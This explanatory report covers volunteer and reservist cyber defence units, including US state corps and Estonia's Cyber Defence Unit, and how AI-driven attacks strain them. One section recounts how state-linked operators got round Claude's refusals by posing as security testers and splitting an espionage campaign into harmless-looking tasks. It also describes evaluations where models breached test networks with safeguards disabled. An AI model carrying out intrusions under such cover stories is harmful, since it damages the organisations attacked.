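# Volunteer and reservist cyber defence units against AI-enabled attacks

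## What volunteer and reservist cyber units do

A volunteer cyber unit is an organised group whose members defend computer networks outside their normal jobs, mostly without pay. A typical member is a network administrator or security analyst who works for a bank or university during the week and spends some evenings and a few days a year helping a town hall, a school district or a national defence organisation. Some states also keep a cyber reserve of trained people whom they can call into paid or military service for cyber tasks. Attackers now use AI for parts of their work, which lets them strike faster and in more places, many of which have no security staff.

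The US Homeland Security Act of 2002 provided for local teams of technical volunteers, and Michigan founded the first state-run unit in 2013, according to the National Governors Association's *Re-Envisioning State Cyber Response Capabilities* (2022). Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025) counted six US states with active units by August 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that New Jersey launched another that December.

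### Five kinds of unit

Svantesson and Haataja (2025), in *Volunteer Cyber Forces to Strengthen Australia's Defence*, compared volunteer groups in Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Taiwan, Ukraine and the United States and concluded that no single model fits everywhere. Five kinds of group matter for defending networks.

A unit in a voluntary defence force is part of the military chain of command but not of the regular army. The best-known example is Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit, whose unpaid members support state bodies and critical infrastructure. Its commander reports through the Estonian Defence League to the head of the armed forces, and each new member needs two referees who already belong to the unit. In Sweden, by contrast, the Voluntary Radio Organisation, one of 18 volunteer defence organisations, recruits and trains people who then sign contracts for posts in the country's total defence,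 a system in which armed forces, authorities, firms and citizens share one national defence plan. In 2022 the Swedish Armed Forces gave the organisation money and a mandate to lead the other 17 on cyber matters.

A state cyber corps is a volunteer unit run by a US state government. The New Jersey Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Cell (NJCCIC), a division of the state's homeland security office, directs New Jersey's corps. Its *New Jersey Civilian Cyber Resilience Corps Charter* requires applicants to have practical experience, such as three years in network defence or system administration, and to pass a criminal background check. Applicants who have a job should also bring a letter of support from their employer. Members are unpaid and may help state and local government, schools, public utilities and private operators of critical infrastructure, but generally not ordinary small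 businesses. The Ohio Cyber Reserve, by contrast, operates under the National Guard and pays its members for incident work. That work begins with activation, the legal act by which an authority (in Ohio the governor) calls a volunteer unit to a task.

An independent civic group does not answer to a government. Private individuals founded Finland's Community Cyber Response Force in March 2020 to help healthcare providers and other critical services, and they never registered it as an organisation. A steering committee reviews requests and passes those it accepts to a small group of trusted experts, who decide whether to take part. Similar American efforts include nonprofit programmes that send company experts to charities or water utilities, and university clinics where students carry out free risk assessments for local organisations. Aspen Digital counts more than 33 of these clinics.

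An open-source project least resembles a unit. Its contributors write and repair software whose code anyone may read, use and change, and much commercial software contains such code. No state directs the work. Anyone can propose a change, but maintainers review the proposals, decide which to accept and release fixes. Newcomers become maintainers by earning the trust of the existing ones. Companies employ some maintainers, but many are unpaid. Maintainers never visit victims. They protect all users of the software by fixing flaws before attackers find them, or soon after.

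A military reserve consists of people with civilian careers whom the armed forces train and can call up. They serve under officers, are subject to military entry rules, and are paid for the time they serve. *"Analogue" and "Digital" Reserve Forces* distinguishes traditional reserves, which supply numbers, from reservists with digital skills, who supply scarce expertise. One of its examples is Britain's Cyber Reserve Force, which supports the Ministry of Defence. The United States has legislated for a civilian variant. Svantesson and Haataja describe a pilot scheme under which the Army may appoint up to 50 specialists to support US Cyber Command, who count as federal employees only while they belong to the reserve.

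Members' right to refuse a deployment may matter more to response planners than whether they are paid. New Jersey asks its members in writing to accept each deployment, and they may decline for any reason. Estonian volunteers choose whether to take on a duty but must then follow orders until it ends. Military reservists may have no choice, depending on national law. Planners therefore can't count on the same number of people from rosters of the same size. Nearly all these units vet their members. The main exception is Ukraine's IT Army, which anyone could join online to attack Russian targets. It raises questions about legal status in war that defensive work at home mostly avoids.

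### The work, from audit to recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the handling of an attack into detection, response and recovery. Preparation supports all three and includes setting policy, knowing one's own systems and risks, and putting safeguards in place.

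Volunteers spend much of their time helping organisations prepare for attacks. In an audit, they list an organisation's machines and accounts, check whether its software is up to date, test whether its backups restore, and provide a list of repairs in order of urgency. They also teach staff to recognise fraudulent email and talk managers through a simulated attack. The National Governors Association found in 2022 that assessments in Wisconsin were on course to take as many hours as incident response.

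Volunteers are poorly suited to monitoring because someone has to check alerts even in the middle of the night. Organisations that can afford it buy managed detection and response (MDR), a service that monitors their systems and alerts them to attacks. Texas and Louisiana fund regional security operations centres. Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities* describes these as shared facilities where professionals and students work together to detect and respond to incidents across a region.

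A CERT (computer emergency response team) is a standing office that receives incident reports, warns others and coordinates. European Union law uses the name CSIRT (computer security incident response team). Under the *NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, the EU's main law on the security of important services, member states can designate an existing CERT as a CSIRT. *The Tasks of a CSIRT under NIS 1 and NIS 2* (2023), from the Luxembourg research project EnCaViBS, lists the duties, which include monitoring threats nationally, issuing early warnings and, on request, helping important organisations monitor their own networks. Organisations outside the directive's scope may report significant incidents voluntarily, but states may deal with compulsory reports first, so small bodies can wait longer.

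Incident response means finding out what an intruder did, containing the attack, removing the intruder's access and restoring systems. In 2012, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the previous version of its incident response guide, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months because attacks are more complex and reach further into an organisation. This is a particular problem for volunteers, since few employers will release an analyst for a month.

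### A town hit by ransomware

In a hypothetical case, a town of 5,000 people in an American state with a cyber corps employs one IT technician. At seven on a Monday morning, the clerk finds that no file will open and every screen shows a demand for money. The town has been hit by ransomware, a program that encrypts an organisation's data so that the attacker can sell the decryption key.

The technician disconnects the town from the internet and calls for help. In Michigan, the call would go to the state police, who discuss with the corps whether the case needs a criminal investigation. In Wisconsin, it would go to the emergency management duty officer. The National Governors Association notes that Wisconsin also tells insured victims to call their insurer at the same time, because the insurer's paperwork can cause delays that let the damage grow.

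By midday the corps has found four available members: a team leader, a network administrator, a system administrator and a forensics specialist. Before they touch any systems, the town agrees to terms on confidentiality, access and liability. In urgent cases, NJCCIC's rules for New Jersey allow an agreement by email or word of mouth, with a written one to follow.

The team's first job is to stop the attack from spreading. The network administrator cuts the links between the town's offices and blocks all remote access, but leaves the infected machines switched on because their memory may hold traces of the attacker. The forensics specialist copies disks and logs before anyone cleans them, both to learn what happened and to preserve evidence the police may need. By evening, the copies show that the attacker logged in eleven days earlier with a stolen password, copied the tax records and deleted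 the backups stored on the same network. The system administrator checks which servers are still clean. The team leader takes the findings to the mayor, who decides whether to shut down the payment system, whether to pay the ransom and what to tell residents.

The CERT, largely the NJCCIC in New Jersey, receives technical traces such as the addresses the attacker connected from. Its staff compare them with other reports and warn towns that use the same remote-access product. The police open a criminal case and copy the evidence, but they do not repair computers. On Wednesday the insurer's private contractor arrives and takes over the investigation. In Wisconsin, the volunteers' on-site work would normally end at this point. A town without insurance would have to keep the volunteers longer or pay a firm itself.

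Over the next two weeks, the contractor and the technician wipe the infected machines, change every password and rebuild the systems from an older backup on a disk in the clerk's safe. They restore emergency dispatch first, then payroll and water billing, and finally the archive. The corps finishes its work with a debrief and a written report. Michigan's longest deployment up to 2022 lasted two weeks, so volunteers in a case like this would help during the first days and leave most of the rebuilding to contractors.

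### Why states turn to volunteers

Governments use volunteer cyber units mainly because they cannot hire enough specialists. In 2022 the National Governors Association reported that the world's cybersecurity workforce had grown by 700,000 in a year and that demand still exceeded supply. Private firms also pay better. Razeeq (2024), in *Laying the Legal Foundation for Civilian Cyber Corps*, argues that volunteering gives states access to experts they might otherwise be unable to employ. A state that cannot match a bank's salary may still get the bank's analyst for a few days. Michigan, for example, asks its members for up to ten days a year of training and exercises.

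Demand is also uneven. A permanent team large enough for the worst week of the year would have little to do in most other weeks, so states look for surge capacity, meaning extra trained people who are available for a short time when the permanent staff can't meet demand. New Jersey created its corps partly to provide this capacity.

Some volunteer programmes help community organisations, meaning schools, small utilities, rural hospitals, municipalities and nonprofits with little or no security staff. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls them "target-rich, cyber-poor" in its *Cyber Volunteer Resource Center*. Aspen Digital notes that most of them are not important enough to national security to be a federal priority, and that federal help was shrinking in 2025 as staff left CISA and grant programmes lapsed. Aspen Digital favours volunteering and runs a network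 of such programmes, but it concedes that they lack the capacity and geographic spread to reach every organisation in need.

There is little evidence that volunteers shorten outages. Razeeq contrasts Cleveland, which called on the Ohio Cyber Reserve after a ransomware attack in June 2024, with Clay County, Indiana, which was attacked at about the same time and had no such corps. Clay County declared a disaster, and most of its functions were still offline nearly a month later. But the attacks and networks were different, and a month offline is not unusual now that recovery often takes weeks or longer. The comparison makes it plausible that volunteers help, but it doesn't show how much.

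### The fire brigade comparison

People who promote these units often compare them to volunteer fire brigades. The Finnish group's name translates as "cyber volunteer fire brigade", and when New York City considered a volunteer corps, Columbia SIPA (2020), a team of graduate students, studied volunteer firefighters as one of its models. Much of the comparison holds. A village cannot keep a full-time crew for a rare emergency, so neighbours train together in quiet months, inspect buildings and respond when there is a fire. The students also noticed that without a "good samaritan" statute for cyber volunteers, it was unclear who would be liable if their help caused damage.

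Natasha Cohen and Peter Singer of the think tank New America chose a different model, the Civil Air Patrol, an American auxiliary of civilian pilots. Nextgov's *It's Time to Organize Volunteer Hackers, Think Tank Says* (2018) reported that, under their proposal, volunteers would have taken over low-sensitivity tasks after that year's ransomware attack on Atlanta, freeing the city's IT staff for harder work. This job is more modest than firefighting and may be more realistic for people who have never seen the network before.

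An attacker differs from a fire in two ways. First, an attacker watches the responders and adapts. Someone still inside the town's network can read the team's planning emails and switch to a second hidden account when the team closes the first. Responders therefore have to communicate over separate channels and assume that they have not yet found everything. Second, attackers can target the responders themselves. New Jersey keeps its members' names confidential for that reason, although the Finnish group publishes names and photographs so that the public can see who is helping.

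The other difference is scale. A brigade facing a large fire can call in its neighbours, who are usually free because fires are local. But if two hundred towns use the same remote-access product, a single flaw in it exposes them all at once, and the neighbouring teams are busy too. Wisconsin keeps several team leaders and deputies ready for simultaneous incidents, and brings in senior state officials to weigh competing needs when an attack affects many organisations. This helps the state decide where to send its volunteers, but doesn't give it more of them. The same flaw may also affect the companies where the volunteers work, and *"Analogue" and "Digital" Reserve Forces* warns that in a crisis these specialists are often critical to their own employers' security. A unit can therefore lose members to their day jobs when it needs them most.

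## How AI has changed the speed and volume of attacks

AI can make volunteer defence harder. An attack may finish before a team assembles, many organisations may need help in the same week, and people who once lacked the skill to break into a network may be able to do so with a model's help. By December 2026, tests had shown that AI models could carry out whole intrusions. British officials expected attacks to increase as a result, but had not yet seen this happen.

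### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

The best-documented attack in which AI carried out most steps with little human direction dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number.

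Human operators chose the targets, and their software divided each operation into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude, which mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they copied. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but the operators claimed to be security professionals testing defences, and each task looked harmless on its own.

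Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People mainly decided when an operation should move to its next stage and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person can supervise many intrusions, and Claude worked on several targets in parallel.

Claude's errors slowed the attackers. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

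Sceptics have reason to doubt the details of Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that outside investigators could compare with their own records. It inferred the model's share of the work partly from the pace and volume of requests. Any such percentage depends on how the work is counted, because choosing a target takes minutes but shapes the rest of the attack. Anthropic also sells AI for defence, so it has a commercial interest in having the threat taken seriously. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, which suggests that AI saved them labour more than it gave them new methods.

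Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident response business, saw a smaller role for AI in 2025, when they spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations. *M-Trends 2026* states that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most intrusions still came from human and systemic failures (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant did find malicious programs that queried language models while running, and one that used AI tools already on a victim's machine to search for files.

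### What models could do by the end of 2026

Public accounts of criminal or state attacks in 2026 contain less detail. Anthropic published another misuse report that September, and a malware research library lists 37 tracked groups under it, but the list does not show how many of them broke into a network. Some of the clearest cases came from testing. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

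Controlled tests give a better measure of progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that a later version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed an attack on a second network in three of ten.

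AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the company's two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's median successful run at 42.6 hours and $429 in model usage, and GPT-6.2 Astra's at 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

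These results have limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so ordinary users would not get the same performance. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most company networks, had no real users or cloud systems, and through a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the test could not show whether a model would escape detection. This last limit matters less for the organisations that volunteers help, because a town with one technician usually has nobody watching its network at night.

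### Faster attacks

The standard measure of attackers' speed is time to exploit, the time between a software flaw becoming public and its first use in an attack. Google's analysts measure it from the release of the patch, the update that fixes the flaw. Their average was 63 days in 2018 and, by Mandiant's count, five in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative average means attackers typically use a flaw before a patch exists. Even a town that installs every update on the day it appears would be too late for many of these attacks.

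AI cannot explain most of this decline, because the average had already dropped to five days before models could run intrusions. The series also ends before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. The closest substitute for that year comes from VulnCheck, an American company that tracks the flaws attackers use. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

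Google's figure of minus seven days and VulnCheck's of 80 days measure different things. Google's is an average, which a few flaws can pull far down if attackers used them for months before anyone noticed. VulnCheck's is a median, counts from publication and includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started using. Garrity's figures for the earliest attacks show little acceleration. Although VulnCheck's median fell, attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. The share used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

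Attackers also act faster once they are inside. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the groups now cooperate more closely, with the first often installing the second's software during the initial break-in. But the median time that intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 11 to 14 days, largely because spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities stayed hidden for months.

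*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups. Speed is a particular problem for volunteers because they need time to gather. In the hypothetical town hit by ransomware, the corps had found four available members by midday, five hours after the clerk discovered the locked files. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about as long. A team that assembles after the damage appears cannot interrupt an intrusion that ran overnight, but volunteers can help by closing security gaps before an attack and restoring systems after it.

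### More flaws and more attacks at once

Security researchers give each publicly reported software flaw a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI.

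Attackers have exploited only a small share of the published flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws by mid-November. It stayed near that level during 2026, but has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023, according to Garrity. In the first half of 2026, the number of published flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, and the number of exploited flaws was 10% higher.

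Talos, the threat research unit of the network equipment maker Cisco, found a similar gap using a different list. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 37%. Microsoft's October 2026 update covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already used.

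More known flaws need not bring proportionally more successful attacks. Many of the people searching for flaws are defenders, who report them so that the software's makers can fix them. Attackers need only one way in, so they favour flaws in products that many organisations connect to the internet. They ignore flaws that offer little control or require access they lack. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the newly exploited flaws in Garrity's data. Many intrusions also start without a software flaw. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions and through phone calls that tricked staff in another 11%.

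So far, attackers do not seem to favour flaws found with AI. Garrity traced 1,061 of these flaws and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. They may still be more dangerous when used. Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Google found these flaws more often let an attacker run programs remotely on a victim's machine.

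The low percentage is only partly reassuring. Attackers often first exploit a flaw months or years after its publication, so Garrity considers it too early to know whether exploitation will catch up. Even if the percentage stays constant, the number of exploited flaws will rise as more flaws are published. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. The 1,363 reported by mid-November 2026 would be an increase of more than half, with seven weeks of the year left. But VulnCheck counted only 495 in the first six months, so either exploitation rose steeply after June or the company defined the two counts differently.

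None of these numbers measures attacks, and a single flaw in a widely used product can matter more than thousands of obscure ones. The direct evidence on attacks is weaker and less alarming. In November 2026, British officials said they had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, nevertheless warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He argued that AI lets attackers find and use old, long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. The backlog of unfixed flaws in open-source software gives attackers more to exploit.

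If that forecast is right, the number of simultaneous attacks will strain volunteer units more than the speed of any one attack. A corps can prepare for a fast attack by doing more work in advance, but simultaneous calls will soon occupy all of its few teams.

### Less skilled attackers

The evidence is weakest on whether AI has enabled attacks by people who could not have managed an intrusion before. Investigators can time an attack and count its victims, but they rarely learn how skilled the attacker was. Anthropic writes that less experienced and poorly funded groups can now "potentially" run large operations. Its main case does not demonstrate this, because the group behind it was well funded, professionally coordinated and able to build its own software around the model.

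In AISI's more relevant tests, the models found their way through Zero Energy without human help, and a successful run cost a median of $168, less than a few hours of a specialist's time. The safeguards that AI companies build into their products are still the main barrier to unskilled attackers gaining that ability. They offer no protection once comparable open-weight models are available, because anyone can download these and run them with the safeguards removed. KBY Technologies reports that open-weight models trail the best models by four to six months, and that the NCSC therefore expects them to reach similar cyber capability during 2027.

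The NCSC had earlier forecast that, in the years to 2027, AI tools would "highly likely" give more state and non-state groups access to AI-enabled intrusion. Small organisations could lose some of the protection they get from being unprofitable to attack. A skilled criminal has little reason to spend a week on a village water utility, but an unskilled one with a cheap model might try every utility in the state. Volunteers are relatively well prepared for these attacks, which would probably exploit old software and reused passwords, the weaknesses an ordinary audit looks for.

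### What governments ask of organisations

Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. In April, NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) told managers that newly found flaws would let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. On 22 June, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the agency heads expected advanced AI to pose a greater risk than previously thought. It also reports their warning that governments' and businesses' assumptions about risk could be out of date within months, and their advice to act early and prepare to withstand attacks.

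The Zero Energy results prompted the next warning, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which appeared on 1 December, the same day as AISI's findings. Models could now break into a network that followed many recommended practices, whereas in April they had broken into only a weakly defended one. According to KBY Technologies' summary, the NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of official security standards. It does not claim that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation, and it thinks defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

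The NCSC asks organisations to redo any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, then remove from the internet every system that does not need to be there and replace or disconnect old systems that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. For the rest of the network, it recommends passkeys (a replacement for passwords that is harder to steal), tested backups and incident response practice. It wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days and to monitor them continuously. KIberblick describes a CISA directive of June 2026 that gives American federal agencies longer, allowing three days for the most dangerous flaws, and requires them to check whether an intruder has already got in.

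Volunteers with day jobs cannot patch a town's systems within hours or monitor them continuously, but they can help the town expose less to the internet. Over a few evenings, an audit team can list every system the town has connected to the internet, find out who is responsible for each one and help the town's technician disconnect those nobody needs. Disconnecting them also protects the town against flaws that have no patch yet, because attackers can no longer reach those systems directly from the internet.

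## Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit

Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit was formed in response to a national emergency. Its founders put it inside a voluntary military organisation that already had commanders, thousands of members and its own law. Most of the rules for its members were therefore written for armed volunteers, and parliament has only partly adapted them for people who work on computers.

### From the 2007 attacks to the founding

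In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Riots followed, and over about three weeks attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with so much traffic that many stopped working. Few countries relied on online services as heavily as Estonia, where banks had worked together on secure internet banking since 1996 and people had been able to vote online since 2005.

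Many of the specialists who fought off the attacks already knew one another. *The Cyber Defence Unit of the Estonian Defence League* (Kaska, Osula and Stinissen, 2013), a study from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes how companies, universities and the state had cooperated on computer security since the late 1990s. In 2006 Estonia set up a national CERT, and the largest banks and telecommunications companies signed an agreement with the economy ministry to make online services safer. When the attacks began, a bank's security staff could turn to people they already worked with. Estonians generally saw this cooperation as a major reason the response succeeded.

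In September 2007 Ülo Jaaksoo, the head of the software company Cybernetica, proposed a "Cyber Defence League" modelled on the Estonian Defence League, the country's voluntary defence organisation. The minister of defence liked the idea. An informal network started inside the Defence League soon afterwards, and volunteers formed the first local groups in Tallinn and Tartu in 2009.

Some sources date the unit to 2010 and others to 2011. The government legally founded it by regulation in January 2011. The earlier date probably arose because officials drafted the regulation in November 2010 and the volunteers were already holding seminars that year.

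### A district without territory

The Estonian Defence League dates from November 1918. By 1940 it had 42,000 members in a population of 1.13 million. It ceased to exist that June under Soviet occupation, and Estonians restored it in 1990. It now has about 18,000 members, not counting its women's and youth organisations.

The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, sets the League's tasks and structure in *The Estonian Defence League Act* (2013). Under the Act, the League is a legal person in public law, which means it can sign contracts in its own name and only parliament can widen or narrow its rights. The Cyber Defence Unit has no legal personality of its own, so a ministry that wants its help makes the agreement with the League.

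In July 2024 the unit became one of the League's districts, joining 15 that each cover part of the country. *Kaitseliidu kodukorra muutmine* (Põllumäe, 2024), a defence ministry memorandum on the League's rules of procedure, explains that the change brought the unit's organisation into line with the other districts. A professional soldier commands each district, so the volunteers work under a full-time officer. When Kaska and colleagues studied the unit, its commander reported directly to the commander of the League, who answers to the Commander of the Defence Forces.

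The military has less control in peacetime than this chain suggests. According to the explanatory memorandum to the 2013 Act, cited by Kaska and colleagues, the Commander of the Defence Forces has direct authority only over the League's military training, but takes charge of the whole organisation in wartime. Bodies elected by the members approve the League's budget and development plan. The League also takes part in civilian policy. The 2021 version of Riigi Teataja's *Vabariigi Valitsuse julgeolekukomisjoni põhimäärus*, the statute of the government's security committee, lists it among the 21 members of the national Cyber Security Council, along with ministries, the police and the intelligence service.

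In 2013 the unit had local groups in Tallinn and Tartu and a team of "architects" who looked for new tools and worked on making different systems compatible. Volunteers and paid employees staffed its headquarters, where separate sections handled logistics, analysis and training. The unit's statutes required a review of this structure at least once a year, but Kaska and colleagues found that nobody had updated the structure since 2011.

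### Who may join

Only active members can take part in all of the League's work, and they must be Estonian citizens aged 18 or over. The Act excludes people with a criminal record for a serious intentional crime, people who took part in persecuting Estonians for their political beliefs or loyalty to the country, and anyone who lies on their application. Since 2024 the League must also turn away people who have cooperated with a foreign intelligence service or acted against Estonia's security.

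The unit also requires knowledge and experience in information security, which can include law, policy or teaching as well as technical work. Kaska and colleagues trace the two-referee rule to the government's older statutes for the League and to the unit's guidance for applicants. The rule does not come from the Act. Referees are morally but not legally responsible for the candidate. Under the statutes in force in 2013, someone who knew no members could take part as a candidate for up to a year, without a member's rights or duties.

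Põllumäe sets out the admission procedure that the ministry proposed for 2024. The applicant submits the papers to a local subunit, which sends them to the League's headquarters for a background check. The subunit's board may then interview the applicant, and its members have to agree on a recommendation. The head of the district, here the commander of the Cyber Defence Unit, decides within 60 days of receiving a complete application. A procedure of this length suits a unit that wants people it can trust with a ministry's network. It also prevents the unit from taking on many new members during a crisis, so it has to recruit them beforehand.

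In 2013 the League applied the same health requirements to network analysts as to infantrymen, and Kaska and colleagues thought some of these requirements kept out useful people for no good reason. Members who go on duty must still have had a medical examination, but Parliament has changed the rules so that, since 2024, a valid driving licence has counted as proof.

Adult foreigners can apply to be supporting members, and the League can elect a foreigner of outstanding merit as an honorary member. Supporting members may teach, train with the others and help in rescue operations, but the Act does not let the League call on either group for official cyber security tasks. A Finnish security engineer who works for a company in Tallinn could therefore help to prepare an exercise, but could not take part when the authorities asked the unit to deal with a real attack. This restriction deprives the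 unit of some of the specialists that Estonia's technology companies recruit from abroad. Parliament may change the wider rules. In June 2026, 53 members introduced a bill on involving foreign citizens in national defence, according to *Eelnõu saatmine arvamuse andmiseks*, a letter from the parliament's president to the government (Hussar, 2026).

### When orders bind a volunteer

Under the Riigikogu's Act, a member who has a good reason may refuse a duty before starting it, and the League may not punish the refusal. But the person who assigned the duty decides whether to release the member, so the right is narrower than in New Jersey, where volunteers may decline for any reason. The League must put each duty in writing, although in an urgent case a leader may do so afterwards. In practice, as Kaska and colleagues observed, the League relies on the sense of obligation of its members, who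 have sworn an oath. Many hold demanding jobs that they could easily put first, so the unit has to offer training and tasks they find worthwhile.

Once members start a duty, they must follow lawful orders until the person who assigned it considers it finished. They may refuse an order that breaks the law, goes beyond the leader's authority, has nothing to do with the duty or puts anyone's life, health or property in undue danger. The League also can't require members to do work they lack the ability to do, which matters in a unit that includes both lawyers and programmers. Suppose a team is restoring a water company's network after an attack, and its leader orders it to break into the computer the attack came from. If doing so would be a crime, the members may refuse, and must then inform both that leader and the leader's immediate superior. If they obey, they share the liability with the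 person who gave the order.

A member who damages the League's interests through negligence owes it at most six average monthly salaries, but there is no limit for deliberate damage. The cap covers only what the member owes to the League, and the Act leaves outsiders free to claim damages. The cap therefore does not settle who would pay a company whose database a volunteer wiped by mistake. Kaska and colleagues expected this question to become more pressing as the unit gained experience.

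Employers must grant an active member up to 30 days of unpaid leave a year, up from ten in 2013, when the head of the unit requests it in writing. The League may compensate the member at the national average wage, which is well below what an experienced security analyst earns. Thirty days is more than twice the length of Michigan's longest deployment up to 2022, which lasted two weeks. However, the allowance also has to cover military training, so members who spend three weeks on exercises in spring have little leave left to respond to an attack in autumn.

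Mobilisation ends most of this freedom. Membership of the League does not replace the duty to serve in the Defence Forces, which can give a wartime post to any member who is liable for service. Members who are not liable must consent in writing before they receive such a post, but afterwards they cannot leave the League during mobilisation or war. Some of the unit's peacetime members would probably have to report elsewhere, so the League's planners cannot assume that the whole unit will be available in wartime.

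### How the authorities call on the unit

Much of the unit's work needs no activation. The Act gives the League a general task of improving the security of Estonia's residents. Kaska and colleagues argue that this covers preventive help, such as testing a ministry's software, so the League can offer it at any time. They admit that the Act is ambiguous on this point. If a court or ministry read it more strictly, even a routine test would have to go through the formal procedure.

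During an incident, the Act allows an authority to bring in the League to help with "ensuring cyber security under the direction of a competent authority". The government sets the procedure. Riigikogu's *Kaitseliidu seadus* (2013), the Estonian text of the Act, refers here to regulations from July 2014 and June 2017, which also cover help for the police. Kaska and colleagues analysed the March 2013 draft of the cyber regulation, which clearly shows how the government intended activation to work.

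A private hospital whose systems are failing under an attack cannot call in the unit directly. It has to approach the Information System Authority, which is responsible for the security of state systems and coordinates incident response, or another body with security duties, such as the police. The body it approaches must first establish that it can't do the work itself, or can't do it in time, and that no other means are available. It then sends a request, normally in writing, to the commander of the League, stating the purpose, expected tasks and likely duration.

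The League's commander decides whether to send military volunteers when a civilian agency asks for help. The commander has to consider the danger to people, property and critical infrastructure, whether members with the right skills are free, what the operation will cost and which of the League's other tasks will suffer. The commander then picks the members, who must have agreed beforehand and may come from other districts. They work under a leader from the League, who takes instructions from a person appointed by the agency.

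The draft allowed a wide range of work, provided it kept computer services running or protected them from threats. Members could monitor data, analyse malicious software, test systems, reduce threats and help prevent cybercrime. The draft set no time limit and did not restrict help to state-owned systems. Since July 2024 the Act has also given the League the powers of the agency that calls it in, as far as the task requires. Volunteers helping the hospital therefore have the same legal authority for that work as the agency's own staff.

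Different rules apply to requests from the Cyber Command, the part of the Defence Forces that handles military networks and cyber operations. The Defence Forces may involve the League in the country's military defence, preparations for it and military cooperation with other states, but only with the League's consent. Another government regulation sets the detailed tasks and conditions. The Act covers the Defence Forces as a whole, so the Cyber Command has no special right to call on the cyber volunteers.

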